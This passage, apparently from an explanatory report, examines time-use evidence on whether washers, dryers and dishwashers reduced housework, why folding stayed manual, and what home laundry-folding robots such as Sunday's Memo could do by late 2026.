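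One reason is that housewives lost paid help. The United States had about one domestic servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920. Many families, including some poor ones, had also paid a laundress or a commercial laundry. When such a family bought a washer, the housewife spent more time on laundry, even if the washing took less labor than before.

Families also began to expect cleaner clothes and sheets. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives had once washed only the bottom sheet each week and replaced it with the top one, but now they changed both. Teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every week.

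New chores filled some of the saved time too. By 1974 women spent about one working day a week driving and shopping, according to an expert Cowan quotes, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s, when more shops delivered. Bowden and Offer argue in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* that appliances didn't shorten the housewife's day until television gave her something she would rather do.

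Cowan also says that the housewife of the 1980s washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. That is hard to believe as an average. Christine Frederick assumed in a 1922 pamphlet that a family washed about five loads a week, and ten times that would be fifty. The comparison may make more sense for families who once sent most of their washing out.

A much smaller increase would explain the steady hours. Time spent on laundry is the weight of clothes times the minutes per pound:

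weekly hours = pounds washed × hours per pound

If hours per pound fell by 71 percent, as Mrs. Verett's did, while weekly laundry hours rose from 5.8 to 6.2, then households must have washed 3.7 times as many pounds as before. Most homes still had no dryer in 1964, so the time per pound probably fell by less than 71 percent, and a smaller increase in washing would explain the hours. Some of that increase was clothing that laundries and laundresses used to wash.

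Whether rising standards cancel the time saved depends on what families wanted. When washing a shirt takes less time, people should want more clean shirts, and they may be better off for it. But the housewife did nearly all the washing, though the whole family wore the shirts. Cowan still credits the machines with taking the drudgery out of housework, which let women hold a job and run a home without ruining their health.

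### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different people and different chores.

| Estimate | Whose time | Which chores | Period | Change in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanek | Women without jobs | All housework | From 1926 | Almost none |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Average household | Meals, laundry, cleaning | 1900–1975 | From 58 to 18 |
| Gershuny and Robinson | Women | Routine housework | 1965–1985 | A significant fall |
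| Ramey | Women of prime working age | All housework, shopping and family care | 1900–2005 | Down about 18 |
| Ramey | Everyone | All housework, shopping and family care | 1900–2005 | Up slightly |

Researchers disagree partly because some follow housewives and others average all women. Cowan's figures imply about 55 hours of housework a week for full-time housewives and 35 for wives with full-time jobs. The share of married women in the labor force rose from 25 percent in 1950 to 50 percent in 1980. Even if neither group had changed its hours, the average for married women would have dropped from 50 hours to 45.

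Which chores are counted matters as much. Daminger notes that time spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly declined over the century, while time spent on shopping and especially childcare grew. Washing machines don't shorten shopping trips, so including such work in the total obscures much of the appliances' effect, but without it the total doesn't show what women did with the time they saved.

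The fall from 58 hours to 18, which Greenwood and colleagues built into their economic model, is almost certainly too large. The 58 hours, an estimate for 1900, looks too high. The USDA survey covered full-time homemakers when few had modern appliances, and they spent about 45 hours a week on food, cleaning and clothing. The 18 hours looks too low. Greenwood and colleagues cite a national survey in which wives with jobs did 20.2 hours of housework a week in 1976 and wives without jobs did 34. If half of wives had jobs, the average was about 27 hours. Households without a wife, such as those of single men, could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

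Ramey found that housework by women of prime working age fell by about six hours a week from 1900 to 1965 and by another 12 from 1965 to 2005. Men of the same ages did 13 hours more in 2005 than in 1900. A couple's combined housework therefore fell by only about five hours a week in a century. The average for the whole population rose slightly, probably because children, who do little housework, became a smaller share of it.

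The timing of the fall in women's housework hours doesn't match the spread of the washing machine well. Most American homes had running water, electricity and a washer by 1965, but those hours fell only slowly up to then. They fell faster afterwards, as dryers and dishwashers spread, but married women were also taking jobs in large numbers in those years.

### Comparing owners with non-owners

Vanek, Gershuny and Robinson had no data on which diary-keepers owned which machines, so they used the passage of time as a stand-in for appliance ownership. Their results therefore don't show the effect of any one machine.

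*Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) compared the housework of women who had a machine with that of women who didn't. It used the 1997 Australian Time Use Survey, which collected both time diaries and a list of each household's appliances. It found that women with a given appliance rarely did less unpaid work than women without it, and that for some appliances they did more. Women did most of the housework whatever appliances their households owned.

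Jonathan Gershuny, one of the two researchers who had found a fall in routine housework, published a reply the same year, *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). His main objection was that comparing different households is a poor way to learn what happens when one household buys a machine, because families with more washing to do have more reason to buy a washer or a dryer.

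Suppose a family of six would spend eight hours a week on laundry without a dryer and six hours with one, while a couple without a dryer spends three. If only the family buys a dryer, a survey would show six hours of laundry in the home with a dryer and three in the home without. The dryer would seem to add three hours a week, even though it saved the family two.

Comparing owners with non-owners can also overstate the time an appliance saves. *Maids, appliances, and couples' housework* (Stancanelli and Stratton, 2012) found that in Britain and France, people whose time was worth more were more likely to have appliances and to pay for a cleaner. Women whose time was worth more also did less housework. Some of the time that owners seem to save with a dishwasher could therefore be time saved by a cleaner.

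An older American study avoided part of the problem by choosing families of the same size. Nilson (1981), in *Time Spent in Home Care Tasks Related to Ownership and Uses*, analyzed diaries from 208 Utah families, all with two parents and two children. The families recorded two days each in ten-minute blocks between May 1977 and August 1978. The results differed by machine:

- Homemakers with a dishwasher spent less time washing dishes than those without one. Their husbands spent very little time on it either way.
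- Homemakers with a dryer spent no less time on the care of clothes and linens.
- Homemakers with a sewing machine spent considerably more time sewing.
- The total time spent on housework had no significant relationship with the number of appliances a family owned.

The sewing machine illustrates Gershuny's point. People who sew buy sewing machines, and owning one makes it worthwhile to sew more, so owners may spend more time sewing even though the machine speeds up the work. Dryer owners may likewise have washed more often. Hanging out the wash was also only one part of the clothes care that Nilson measured, so a modest time saving would be hard to detect in 208 families.

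The dishwasher result is more persuasive, since the families were the same size and a machine that does the washing should shorten the job. But Nilson didn't adjust for income or for how often the families ate out. Among dishwasher owners, homemakers who ran the machine more often didn't spend measurably less time on dishes, though families who cook more have more dishes, which could hide the saving.

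### Rebates, lotteries and what they show

Researchers can get around the selection problem by studying families who got a machine for reasons unrelated to how much housework they had, but few have done so. The Center for Global Development's *What We Know About Decreasing Domestic Drudgery in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reviewed 25 studies from the past 15 years that used experiments or similar methods. More than half were about cooking fuel and stoves, and none provided rigorous evidence on washing machines or dishwashers. Yet women in these countries spend nearly 30 hours a week on domestic work, and men just under 10.

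Two studies outside that group come closer. *Durable Ownership, Time Allocation, and Female Labor Force Participation* (Tewari and Wang, 2021) examines a Chinese program that gave rural households a rebate on appliances such as refrigerators and washing machines. The government decided who was eligible, so families didn't qualify by having a lot of laundry. Eligible households bought more appliances and did significantly less housework, and most of the change was in women's time. This is good evidence that appliances save time, but the rebate covered several of them, so the study doesn't show how much of the saving came from the washer.

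The Bogotá experiment tested the washer by itself. García-Jimeno and Peña (2016), in *Follow-up Report for “Washing Machines and Gender Roles. A Pilot Study Intervention”*, recruited 194 poor families with young children and no washing machine in six neighborhoods. They held a public raffle in each neighborhood, and 97 families won the right to a new washer. Most winners paid $35 to $70 for a machine worth about $430, nearly two months' income for the average family. Only two families sold theirs, though a sale would have brought in more than a month's income.

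Before the raffle, mothers spent about 5.5 hours a week on laundry. They washed by hand or rented a machine by the hour, and its owner delivered it to their home. Six months after the machines arrived, mothers with a washer spent about 2.5 hours a week less on laundry than those without. The two groups together averaged about four hours, which implies about 5.3 hours for the losers and 2.8 for the winners. The losers' time had hardly changed since before the raffle, and the washer cut the winners' time roughly in half.

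The evidence is weaker than that size suggests. García-Jimeno and Peña compared each winning mother with each losing mother in her neighborhood, adjusting for family characteristics. The winner spent less time on laundry in 268 of 441 pairs, while about 220 would be expected by chance. Luck would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about 5 percent of the time. If they had also counted equally large gaps in the other direction, the figure would be about 9 percent.

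They also left out some families after the raffle, including those where a partner had moved in or out and five that lost the raffle but bought a washer themselves. The main tests covered 110 of the original 194 families. Garcia-Jimeno and Pena registered the trial in May 2016, after the six-month visits, as *Washing Machines, Gender Roles and Female Empowerment in Colombia* (2016). The registration lists no results from the second round of visits, planned for 18 months after the raffle.

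The mothers' leisure, which included sleep, appeared to fall, and they spent more time on childcare relative to housework. Some may also have done more paid work. Their total housework fell too, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Fathers in winning families did no more laundry than fathers in losing ones, even though a training session had encouraged them to use the machine.

Running water may save more time than the washer does. *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) cites a review in which better water supply saved households an average of 76 minutes a day, though the estimates ranged from almost nothing to three and a half hours. The Bogotá washers saved about 21 minutes a day. The pipes and heater therefore probably accounted for much of the time Mrs. Verett saved.

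Assaad and Ragab's own study shows how hard it is to measure the effect of appliances without an experiment. They used time diaries from a 2023 national survey, in which interviewers asked Egyptians about each activity of the previous day and recorded its length in multiples of 15 minutes. Among married women, only a cooker or stove consistently went with less housework, while results for the other appliances were mixed. A third of households had an automatic washer, but fewer than 2 percent had a dishwasher, too few to learn much from. Even the stove result is doubtful, since about 95 percent of households had a cooker or stove and the few without may have been unusual in other ways.

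Assaad and Ragab looked for a factor that would affect appliance ownership but not housework, and couldn't find one. They considered ownership among single women, which Coen-Pirani and colleagues had used in the United States, but few single women in Egypt live on their own. They also report that when the economist Munro applied the method to Brazil, televisions seemed to raise women's employment much as washing machines did. Since a television saves no housework, the results may reflect something else about the places where people own more appliances.

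### Laundry time now

Americans now spend about 10 minutes a day on laundry, or about 1.2 hours a week, according to American Time Use Survey figures in Green Matters' *Americans use 62 hours a year doing laundry* (2026). This covers sorting, washing, drying and folding. The figure is an average per person, including those who did no laundry on the day they described.

Two adults at that average would spend 2.4 hours a week on laundry between them, compared with the 6.2 hours that Cowan gives for a housewife in 1964. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because today's average includes many people who live alone or have no children at home, while many of the 1964 housewives had children. Still, a family would have to spend two and a half times as long on laundry as two average adults to close the gap. Laundry hours have probably fallen since 1964, whereas between 1925 and 1964 more washing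 seems to have used up the time that machines saved.

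## Why did washers and dryers spread although folding was left to people?

Washers and dryers probably spread without a machine for folding because they removed the heaviest work in laundry, while folding is light work that people can put off. Space, energy costs and habit explain better than folding why more than 80 percent of American homes have a dryer and fewer than 30 percent of South Korean homes do, since folding is the same job in every country. It is still unclear how much households would pay for a folding machine, because neither of the two that start-ups announced in the 2010s reached the shops.

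### Three hypotheses

A household might count every step a machine leaves undone against it, ignore those steps, or mind only some of them. Each possibility adds a different penalty to the earlier rule for when a machine is worth buying:

hours saved per year × value of time − penalty > yearly cost

- Whole chore: households want the whole chore done and resist a machine that leaves steps over. The penalty grows with every remaining step.
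- Time and effort: only the hours and effort that the machine removes matter. The penalty is zero, however many steps remain.
- Can wait: what matters is whether people can do the remaining steps later, in one batch and away from the machine. Such steps carry no penalty, but steps that keep someone at the machine do.

The rule already accounts for effort, because most people would pay more to avoid an hour of scrubbing sheets than an hour of folding them.

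If the whole-chore hypothesis is right, folding should have held back both the washer and the dryer. If the can-wait hypothesis is right, folding should not have held back either machine, since people can fold a basket of clothes in front of the television the next day. Feeding a wringer, however, should have held back the early washer. If only time and effort count, both steps should have mattered only by making the saving smaller.

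### What the dryer took over

A dryer saves people from carrying wet clothes outside, pegging up each piece, and taking everything down when it is dry, or sooner if it rains. They only have to move the load from one machine to another. BuildingGreen, which publishes advice on sustainable building, recommends clotheslines but lists lack of time, bad weather and a preference for softer clothes among the reasons people don't use them.

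A dryer also gives people more choice about when to do the work. Clothes left wet in the washer go sour and need washing again, according to *Invisible Household*, an article from Poplin, a company that sells laundry services. People who use a clothesline therefore have to hang the load soon after the wash ends, preferably in dry weather. People with a dryer also have to empty the washer in time, but moving the load takes only a minute or two, and they can do it at any hour. The dry clothes can then sit for days, though they crease and take longer to fold.

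According to Sense, a maker of home energy monitors, the American dryer began with J. Ross Moore, a North Dakota farmer who was tired of hanging out clothes in winter. Moore put a small oven in a shed full of wet laundry, later developed an oil-heated drum, and sold the idea to a Wisconsin manufacturer. The first consumer model went on sale in 1938. Sense estimates that 6 percent of American households had dryers in 1955, which fits the other estimates for that decade.

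American dryer owners use the machine for nearly everything they wash, although a clothesline costs nothing to run. EIA groups households by the number of loads they do each week. Based on the midpoint of each range, households that used their dryers in 2024 averaged about 4.3 dryer loads a week, and those that used their washers averaged about 4.2 washer loads.

A dryer costs little to run compared with the time it saves. American households spend more than $7 billion a year on energy for dryers, according to *Clothes dryers and the bottom line* (Davenport, 2025), a University of Michigan article. That is about $64 a year for each dryer in use, or 29 cents a load. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 29 cents pays for less than two and a half minutes of work.

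The Michigan researchers also estimate that a household could save more than $2,100 over a dryer's life by always using a line, which probably includes the machine's price. Over ten years that comes to about 95 cents a load, or about eight minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If pegging up a piece takes ten seconds and taking it down takes five, a load of 30 pieces takes seven and a half minutes, plus two trips to the line. So a dryer roughly breaks even for someone who values an hour of this work at the minimum wage, and easily pays for itself for someone who values it at twice that.

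Dryer ownership in the United States kept rising even as fewer Americans saw dryers as necessary. Green America, an environmental group, reports that 83 percent of people in a 2006 Pew Research Center survey called a dryer a necessity, compared with 59 percent in 2010. The group attributes the drop to growing awareness of how much energy dryers use, but the recession of 2007–2009 may also have changed what people thought they could do without.

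### Why fewer homes elsewhere have one

According to Davenport, just under 60 percent of British homes and just over 40 percent of German homes have a dryer. ZME Science attributes low ownership in much of Europe and Asia to smaller homes, higher energy costs and more concern for sustainability.

Space is a convincing reason because it also matters within the United States, where people who rent an apartment are about half as likely to have their own dryer as people who own a house. Unseen Japan reports that many Japanese apartments have room for a washer but not for a second machine.

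Energy costs affect how often people run a dryer, and they may stop some from buying one. In a survey reported in Electrolux's *The rise of “Speed Laundering”*, 43 percent of European dryer owners said that worry about energy costs kept them from using their dryers more. Electrolux, which sells dryers, argues that the worry is overdone because its most efficient heat-pump model costs about €0.21 a load to run. But heat-pump dryers cost much more to buy than ordinary ones and had almost no market share in the mid-2000s, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Screening and Evaluation of Energy-using Products (EuP) Final Report*.

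According to the Danish report, Western Europeans bought 4.84 million dryers in 2005 and Eastern Europeans bought 0.06 million. Western Europe had roughly five times as many people, so its sales per person were about 16 times higher. Lower incomes in Eastern Europe probably explain much of the gap. The report also notes strong differences between northern and southern Europe, which may reflect the weather. But dryer ownership differs by almost 20 percentage points between Britain and Germany, which have similar weather.

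Habit and performance matter too. Unseen Japan cites a survey by Esse Online, a Japanese lifestyle site, in which 48.6 percent of people preferred to dry clothes in sunlight, 47.1 percent complained that dryers didn't dry well, and 39.9 percent said dryers took too long. Japanese dryers are often much smaller than American ones, so these complaints may not apply to American machines.

None of these reasons involves folding. The surveys may not have offered folding as an answer, but it can't explain why dryer ownership differs so much between Seoul and Chicago, because a dryer leaves the same folding to people in both cities.

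### How long folding takes, and how much people mind

The available estimates of folding time come from people with something to sell. Gal Rozov, the founder of FoldiMate, a company developing a folding machine, estimated that Americans spend 800,000 hours a day folding 120 million items in laundromats and shared laundry rooms (Mitchell 2019, *Laundry robots could get foothold in the home for automation*). That works out to 24 seconds an item, or ten minutes for a load of 25. Poplin estimates 15 to 20 minutes for a full load.

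At 4.3 loads a week, folding for ten to 20 minutes a load would take 43 to 85 minutes. Two adults who each spend the American average on laundry do about 2.4 hours a week between them, so folding would be 30 to 60 percent of the total. The lower figure is easier to believe, because people hang up some clothes and put others away unfolded. Even so, folding is probably one of the largest parts of the hands-on laundry work left in homes with a washer and dryer.

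More Britons like doing the laundry than dislike it, by 32 percent to 22 percent in a poll reported in YouGov's *Cooking, decluttering and tidying up are chores Britons are more likely to enjoy doing*. Folding seems to be one of the less popular parts. Shiny Shiny's *Study reveals Brits would rather scrub the toilet than clean the oven* (2025) lists the chores Britons dread, apparently in order. Folding and putting away laundry comes sixth and hanging it up comes ninth, although Gen Z named hanging up laundry as the worst chore. If the overall order is right, the dryer replaced hanging up, which Britons mind less than the folding and putting away it left to them.

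People can also dislike a chore without being willing to pay much to avoid it. On the polling site Tellwut, 68 percent of 1,827 voters said they didn't like folding laundry, but only 8 percent thought a folding machine was worth $700 to $800. The voters chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the public, but the gap is large.

The time people spend on a chore is a poor guide to whether they want a machine to do it. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 1,949 people rated how much they wanted a robot to do various activities. It compared the ratings with government data on how long Americans spend on each activity and how they feel while doing it. The desire for a robot had a rank correlation of 0.03 with time spent, −0.36 with happiness and 0.30 with pain, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Among household activities,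 people spent the most time preparing food and drink and were least keen to have a robot do it, but they were much keener to hand over the cleaning up afterwards.

These links are modest. Ray and colleagues ran 42 such comparisons across seven measures and six groups of people, and about two would look significant by chance. People were also rating an imaginary robot with no price. Still, the ratings suggest that how unpleasant a chore is matters at least as much as how long it takes. Men put laundry much higher on their list than women did, though women spend more time on it, so some of the people who most want a robot to do laundry may be those it would save the least work.

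### How ironing shrank without a machine

People can also get rid of a step that machines leave to them by changing their clothes or their standards. After Mrs. Verett, the farm wife in the 1940s study, got electric machines, most of her remaining laundry work was ironing. No machine has since taken over ironing in ordinary homes, yet many people now do little of it.

New fabrics removed much of the need for ironing. In the 1950s and 1960s clothing makers began selling "wash-and-wear" and "permanent press" garments, made from polyester blends or resin-treated cotton, which came out of the wash with few creases. Dryers helped too, because tumbling loosens creases. People also began wearing T-shirts, sweaters and jeans on occasions that had once called for a pressed shirt. It is hard to say how much of the decline in ironing came from new fabrics and how much from more casual clothes.

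Some people stopped ironing. One in five Britons never irons, according to YouGov, about three times as many as never dust or never clean the bathroom. More Britons dislike ironing a lot (25 percent) than any other chore. In 2017, YouGov's *Half the nation dislikes having to do the ironing* found that 50 percent disliked it, compared with 43 percent in the newer poll. The fall may be partly due to people giving up ironing.

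People who still iron now iron fewer kinds of things. In 1913 Balderston and Limerick's laundress routinely pressed the household linen. In a more recent YouGov poll, 30 percent of Britons said they ironed their pillowcases, 23 percent their duvet covers, 20 percent their sheets and 17 percent their tea towels. A washer in 1950 therefore left people with much more work than the same machine would today. People could likewise do less folding if they hung up more of their clothes or cared less about creases in a drawer.

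### Two machines that only folded

Two start-ups tried to sell households a machine for folding. Seven Dreamers Laboratories, a Tokyo company, unveiled Laundroid in 2015. The user dropped in a pile of clean, dry clothes and left it to run unattended, like an automatic washer. According to Ubergizmo (2018), it held 30 to 40 pieces, took about five minutes per piece and could take four hours or more per load.

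Cloth is hard for a machine to handle because it has no fixed shape. Laundroid's software had to recognize each garment, find a place for the robot arms to grip it, and work out whether it was inside out. The machine failed on an inside-out shirt during a filmed demonstration at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, in 2018, according to Reviewed's *Robots will soon be folding your laundry*.

Seven Dreamers planned to charge ¥1.85 million, or about $16,000, for its folding robot. The company raised more than ¥10 billion but missed its sales dates in fiscal 2017 and 2018, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 with debts of ¥2.2 billion. As The Japan Times (2019) reported, a spokesman said the company had run out of money for development and had found it difficult to bring the robot to a satisfactory level.

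FoldiMate's machine was cheaper and did less. The user clipped on each garment by hand, and rollers and arms pulled it in and folded it. Rozov told Popular Science (*It’s 2018 and robots still won’t do our laundry*, 2018) that the company had dropped extras such as perfuming to concentrate on folding. The user also had to adjust the clips when switching from shirts to jeans. As with the wringer washer, a person had to feed the machine one piece at a time. Which?, the British consumer group, warned that users might find this as frustrating as folding by hand.

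In 2019 FoldiMate showed a prototype, with an estimated price of $980, that could fold about 25 pieces of laundry in under five minutes but could not fold socks or sheets. The company never delivered a machine to customers. By 2022 its website was down and it had not tweeted since April 2020, according to MPR News (2022). 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese report on newer folding robots, attributes the failure of such products to high cost and poor reliability.

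The buying rule shows how different the two offers were. The table assumes 4.3 loads a week, 10 to 20 minutes to fold a load by hand, a ten-year machine life, 6 percent interest and no repairs. It also assumes that both machines worked as their makers promised and folded everything.

| | FoldiMate | Laundroid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $980 | $16,000 |
| Yearly cost | $127 | $2,080 |
| Minutes of a person's time per load | 5 | Close to 0 |
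| Hours saved per year | 19 to 56 | 37 to 74 |
| Value of an hour at which it pays | $2 to $7 | $28 to $56 |

Few households would pay $28 an hour or more to avoid folding, so Laundroid would have been too expensive for most people even if it had worked. On these assumptions, FoldiMate would have been worth its price to many families, although it would have saved less time than the table shows because it couldn't fold socks or sheets.

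FoldiMate drew some interest. TechSpot's *Would you spend $800 on a laundry-folding robot?* reported that more than 62,000 people had signed up for free to hear when they could order one. At least 8,000 later paid for a reservation, according to The A.V. Club's *Finally*. That is fewer than one for every 10,000 American homes with a dryer, but they were paying to reserve an unfinished product from an unknown company.

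These failures are therefore weak evidence about demand, because neither machine reached shops, where people could have decided whether to buy it at its price. Folding was still too hard to automate cheaply. MPR News reports that a robot in Pieter Abbeel's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, at first took 20 minutes to fold a towel, and after years of work took a minute and a half. That is still more than three times as long as a person needs for an average item, by Rozov's estimate. Factories had folding machines, but these cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

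### Testing the hypotheses on four machines

The table sets each hypothesis against the record of the wringer washer, automatic washer, dryer and dishwasher.

| Machine | What it left to people | How it spread | Whole chore | Time and effort | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wringer washer | Rinsing and feeding the wringer during the wash; drying, ironing and folding later | In over 60% of US homes with electricity by 1940 and 74% of Canadian homes in 1960 | Mostly against | For | Mostly against |
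| Automatic washer | Drying, ironing and folding, all after the wash | Soon replaced the wringer in the US; total ownership in Canada did not rise | Against | For | For choice of machine, against for ownership |
| Dryer | Some ironing, folding and putting away, at any time | From 10% to 50% of US homes in about 17 years; far less common in much of Europe and Asia | Against | For | For |
| Dishwasher | Loading after meals, unloading before the next load | From 10% to 50% of US homes in about 35 years; a fifth of owners don't run it in a typical week | Weakly for | For | Weakly for |

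This comparison is an inference from four machines, and prices and utilities changed while they were spreading. Dryer prices, for example, fell faster than dishwasher prices. Such changes alone could have produced much of the pattern.

The whole-chore hypothesis fits the evidence worst. A wringer washer left people nearly everything except the washing itself, yet most families with electricity bought one. Commercial laundries offered to do almost the whole chore, but they lost most of their household customers to machines that did much less. Similar services still exist, but most American homes have a washer. Popular Science described one such service, the start-up Rinse, which in 2018 collected, washed and folded laundry for customers in five American cities. The hypothesis better fits the well-off families who paid a laundry in the 1920s, though some of them bought wringer washers in the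 Depression.

The dishwasher is the best remaining evidence that appliances spread more slowly when they leave more steps to people, since it leaves five of the seven steps and spread the slowest. But a dishwasher saves a couple only a few minutes a day, which also explains its slow spread.

The time-and-effort hypothesis fits all four machines, partly because it is so flexible. The dryer owners in Nilson's Utah study spent no less time on clothes care, but the dryer plausibly saved them effort and worry about the weather. Unless researchers measure effort separately, almost any result would fit the hypothesis. Ray and colleagues' data on happiness and pain are a start toward measuring it.

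The can-wait hypothesis holds only in a narrower form. Having to stand over a wringer washer mattered mainly to people with a good alternative, so it can't be a general barrier to adoption. Automatic washers let people leave the room and also saved hours of work, so their success with Americans who could afford them doesn't show which benefit buyers were paying for.

Offering buyers two folding machines at the same price could distinguish between these explanations. One machine would need a person to feed it, and the other would run alone but save no more of the person's time. If buyers preferred the one that ran alone, that would support the can-wait hypothesis in a way that evidence from the four older machines can't.

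## What can home robots do with laundry, dishes and floors in late 2026?

Home robots can now fold most of a basket of clean clothes without help, at two to three minutes a garment. The best evidence is a trial that Sunday, an American start-up, ran in 20 homes in autumn 2026. Robots that people can already buy cost between about $1,700 and $20,000, and the more capable ones still need a remote human for harder jobs. There is much less evidence that home robots can do dishes. Floor cleaning is better established, because robot vacuums have been on sale for more than twenty years.

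### Why cloth is hard, and what changed

A plate is rigid, so a robot can calculate where the plate's edges are from its position and angle. A crumpled shirt can bend anywhere, its folds hide much of the fabric, and it changes shape as soon as a gripper pulls on it. It almost never lands in the same heap twice, so programmers can't write a rule for every heap. Laundroid's makers ran out of money working on this problem, and FoldiMate avoided it by having the user clip in each garment.

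Researchers have made progress by training software on examples. In 2022 one group trained SpeedFolding, a two-armed robot with an overhead camera, on 4,300 actions such as flinging, dragging, and picking up and placing cloth (Michigan Public, 2022). The company Sunday sent thousands of sensor gloves to people, who wear them during chores at home to record their hand movements. It has collected about 10 million recorded household routines from more than 500 homes, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). A routine is not the same unit as a SpeedFolding action, but Sunday's collection is still far larger.

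The recordings matter mainly because they let the robot cope with rooms it has never seen. For Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the company trained versions of its model on different amounts of human data, then gave each the same small amount of extra training. It tested them in settings like those in the extra training and in new ones, with 50 attempts behind each figure:

| Share of human data used (%) | Success in familiar settings (%) | Success in new settings (%) |
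|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 14 |
| 12 | 100 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 92 |
| 50 | 100 | 96 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the human data, the robot folded well only where it had practiced. Adding about an eighth of that data closed most of the gap. A robot that succeeds in all 50 attempts could still have a true failure rate of several percent, so the larger test described below is a better guide to reliability.

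The model can also learn a household's preferred fold quickly. Sunday demonstrated a different folding technique once to each of four copies of the model, and each copy then used its technique on a garment it had not trained on. In November 2025, one of Sunday's investors had told SiliconANGLE (2025), "We have about one-millionth of the data we need." Folding evidently needed much less data than that estimate implied, but how much the rest of the housework needs is unknown.

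### The trial in 20 homes

Sunday's robot, Memo, stands about four feet tall at rest and can reach up to seven feet. It doesn't have to balance, so it stays upright if the power fails. In early December 2026, Sunday published the results of its first home trial on X. According to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions over several weeks, or about 15 garments a session and six sessions a home. It worked without remote control for 99.8 percent of task time and had no hardware failures.

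Memo began folding within 20 minutes of arriving, with no extra training for the new home. Families used an app to tell it how to sort more than 20 types of clothing into four piles. The share of sessions started by voice rose from 77 to 91 percent within a week.

The 99.8 percent is a share of time, so it may make human help look rarer than it was. In Sunday's July tests, a successful fold took 2 minutes 19 seconds on average. At that pace, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2 percent of that is about nine minutes. The average intervention lasted just under three minutes, so operators probably stepped in at least three times, or in about one session in 40. That is still impressive, since a family with a hundred garments a week would need an operator about once every six weeks, or more often if the interventions were shorter.

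The figure also doesn't measure how well Memo folded, because a robot that drops a badly folded shirt on the pile and moves on uses no remote control. The July tests are more informative because graders judged every attempt. Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1 percent) without help. Graders took a star off a fold for each type of flaw, such as a sleeve sticking out by more than two inches. About 74 percent of the folds had no flaw and another 25 percent had one.

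At the July failure rate, there would have been about 17 failures among the 1,860 garments in the home trial, several times the minimum number of interventions. A load of 25 garments would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one failure. Few people would keep a washing machine that failed on one load in five, but a shirt that Memo can't fold takes its owner only half a minute to deal with.

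The graders followed Sunday's own rules, but the company set those rules beforehand, had a second person review each grade and posted videos of every attempt, so skeptics can check the results. The choice of garments is a bigger limitation. Two-fifths were T-shirts and only 19 were blouses. Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear, which make up a good part of the wash in many homes, because people usually pair, sort or hang them instead of folding them.

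The families may also have been easy to please, because Sunday chose them from a waiting list of people who wanted a robot. Sunday had planned to choose 50 households for late 2026, but it reported on 20 and was still recruiting in December. It also updated the software about once a week during the trial, so the results cover different versions of the robot's software.

Memo is slow. Its median time in July was 2 minutes 13 seconds a garment, ranging from 1 minute 14 seconds for shorts to 2 minutes 44 seconds for thin long-sleeved tops. A load of 25 would take nearly an hour, compared with ten to 20 minutes by hand. This is partly because Sunday, as a precaution, trains Memo to move at about half a person's natural pace for most tasks. The hour matters less because nobody has to stand there while Memo works, which is also why most dishwasher owners put up with a two-hour cycle.

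*Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them. It succeeded 99.5 percent of the time at 68 percent of a human worker's rate, so in 18 hours it folded what a person would fold in about 12. An industrial laundry has enough towels to keep such a machine busy overnight, but a family has far fewer, mixed with many kinds of clothing.

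A washer and dryer already do five of the ten steps in laundry, and Memo adds one more, folding. It also makes putting clothes away quicker by sorting them into piles for each person or drawer. But someone still has to gather and sort the dirty clothes, load the washer, move the wet load to the dryer, bring the dry clothes to Memo and carry the piles to the closet. The trial did not cover ironing, making beds or putting clothes away.

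### Robots on sale

Memo is not for sale. Sunday says each one costs about $20,000 to build by hand and expects mass production to cut that by at least half. The table compares Memo with robots and services that companies had begun selling by early December 2026. A dash means no dependable figure is available.

| Robot | Price | Stage | Chores | Speed | Remote help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday Memo | Not on sale | Trial in 20 homes | Folding and sorting clean clothes | About 2¼ minutes a garment | 0.2% of task time |
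| Weave Isaac 1 | $7,999, or $449 a month | On sale, with delivery promised for autumn 2026 | Folding, making beds, tidying rooms | – | For trousers and complex tasks |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | On sale, with first home deliveries due by the end of 2026 | Fetching things, opening doors, turning off lights; folding and tidying with help | – | For any chore it doesn't know |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Second batch of 100 planned for autumn 2026 | What the owner trains it to do | – | – |
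| Humanoid cleaning service | Fee for the service | Offered by a San Francisco company | House cleaning | – | – |

Isaac 1 is the clearest case of a robot that does part of a chore itself and leaves the rest to a remote operator. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). The robot rolls on wheels and has no fingers, which helps Weave sell it for less than humanoid rivals (Popa, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, 2026). It runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge. IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026) reports that it folds simple items such as shirts and shorts by itself but needs a remote operator, watching through its cameras, to control its arms for trousers. Memo folded 84 of 85 pairs of trousers in July without a remote operator.

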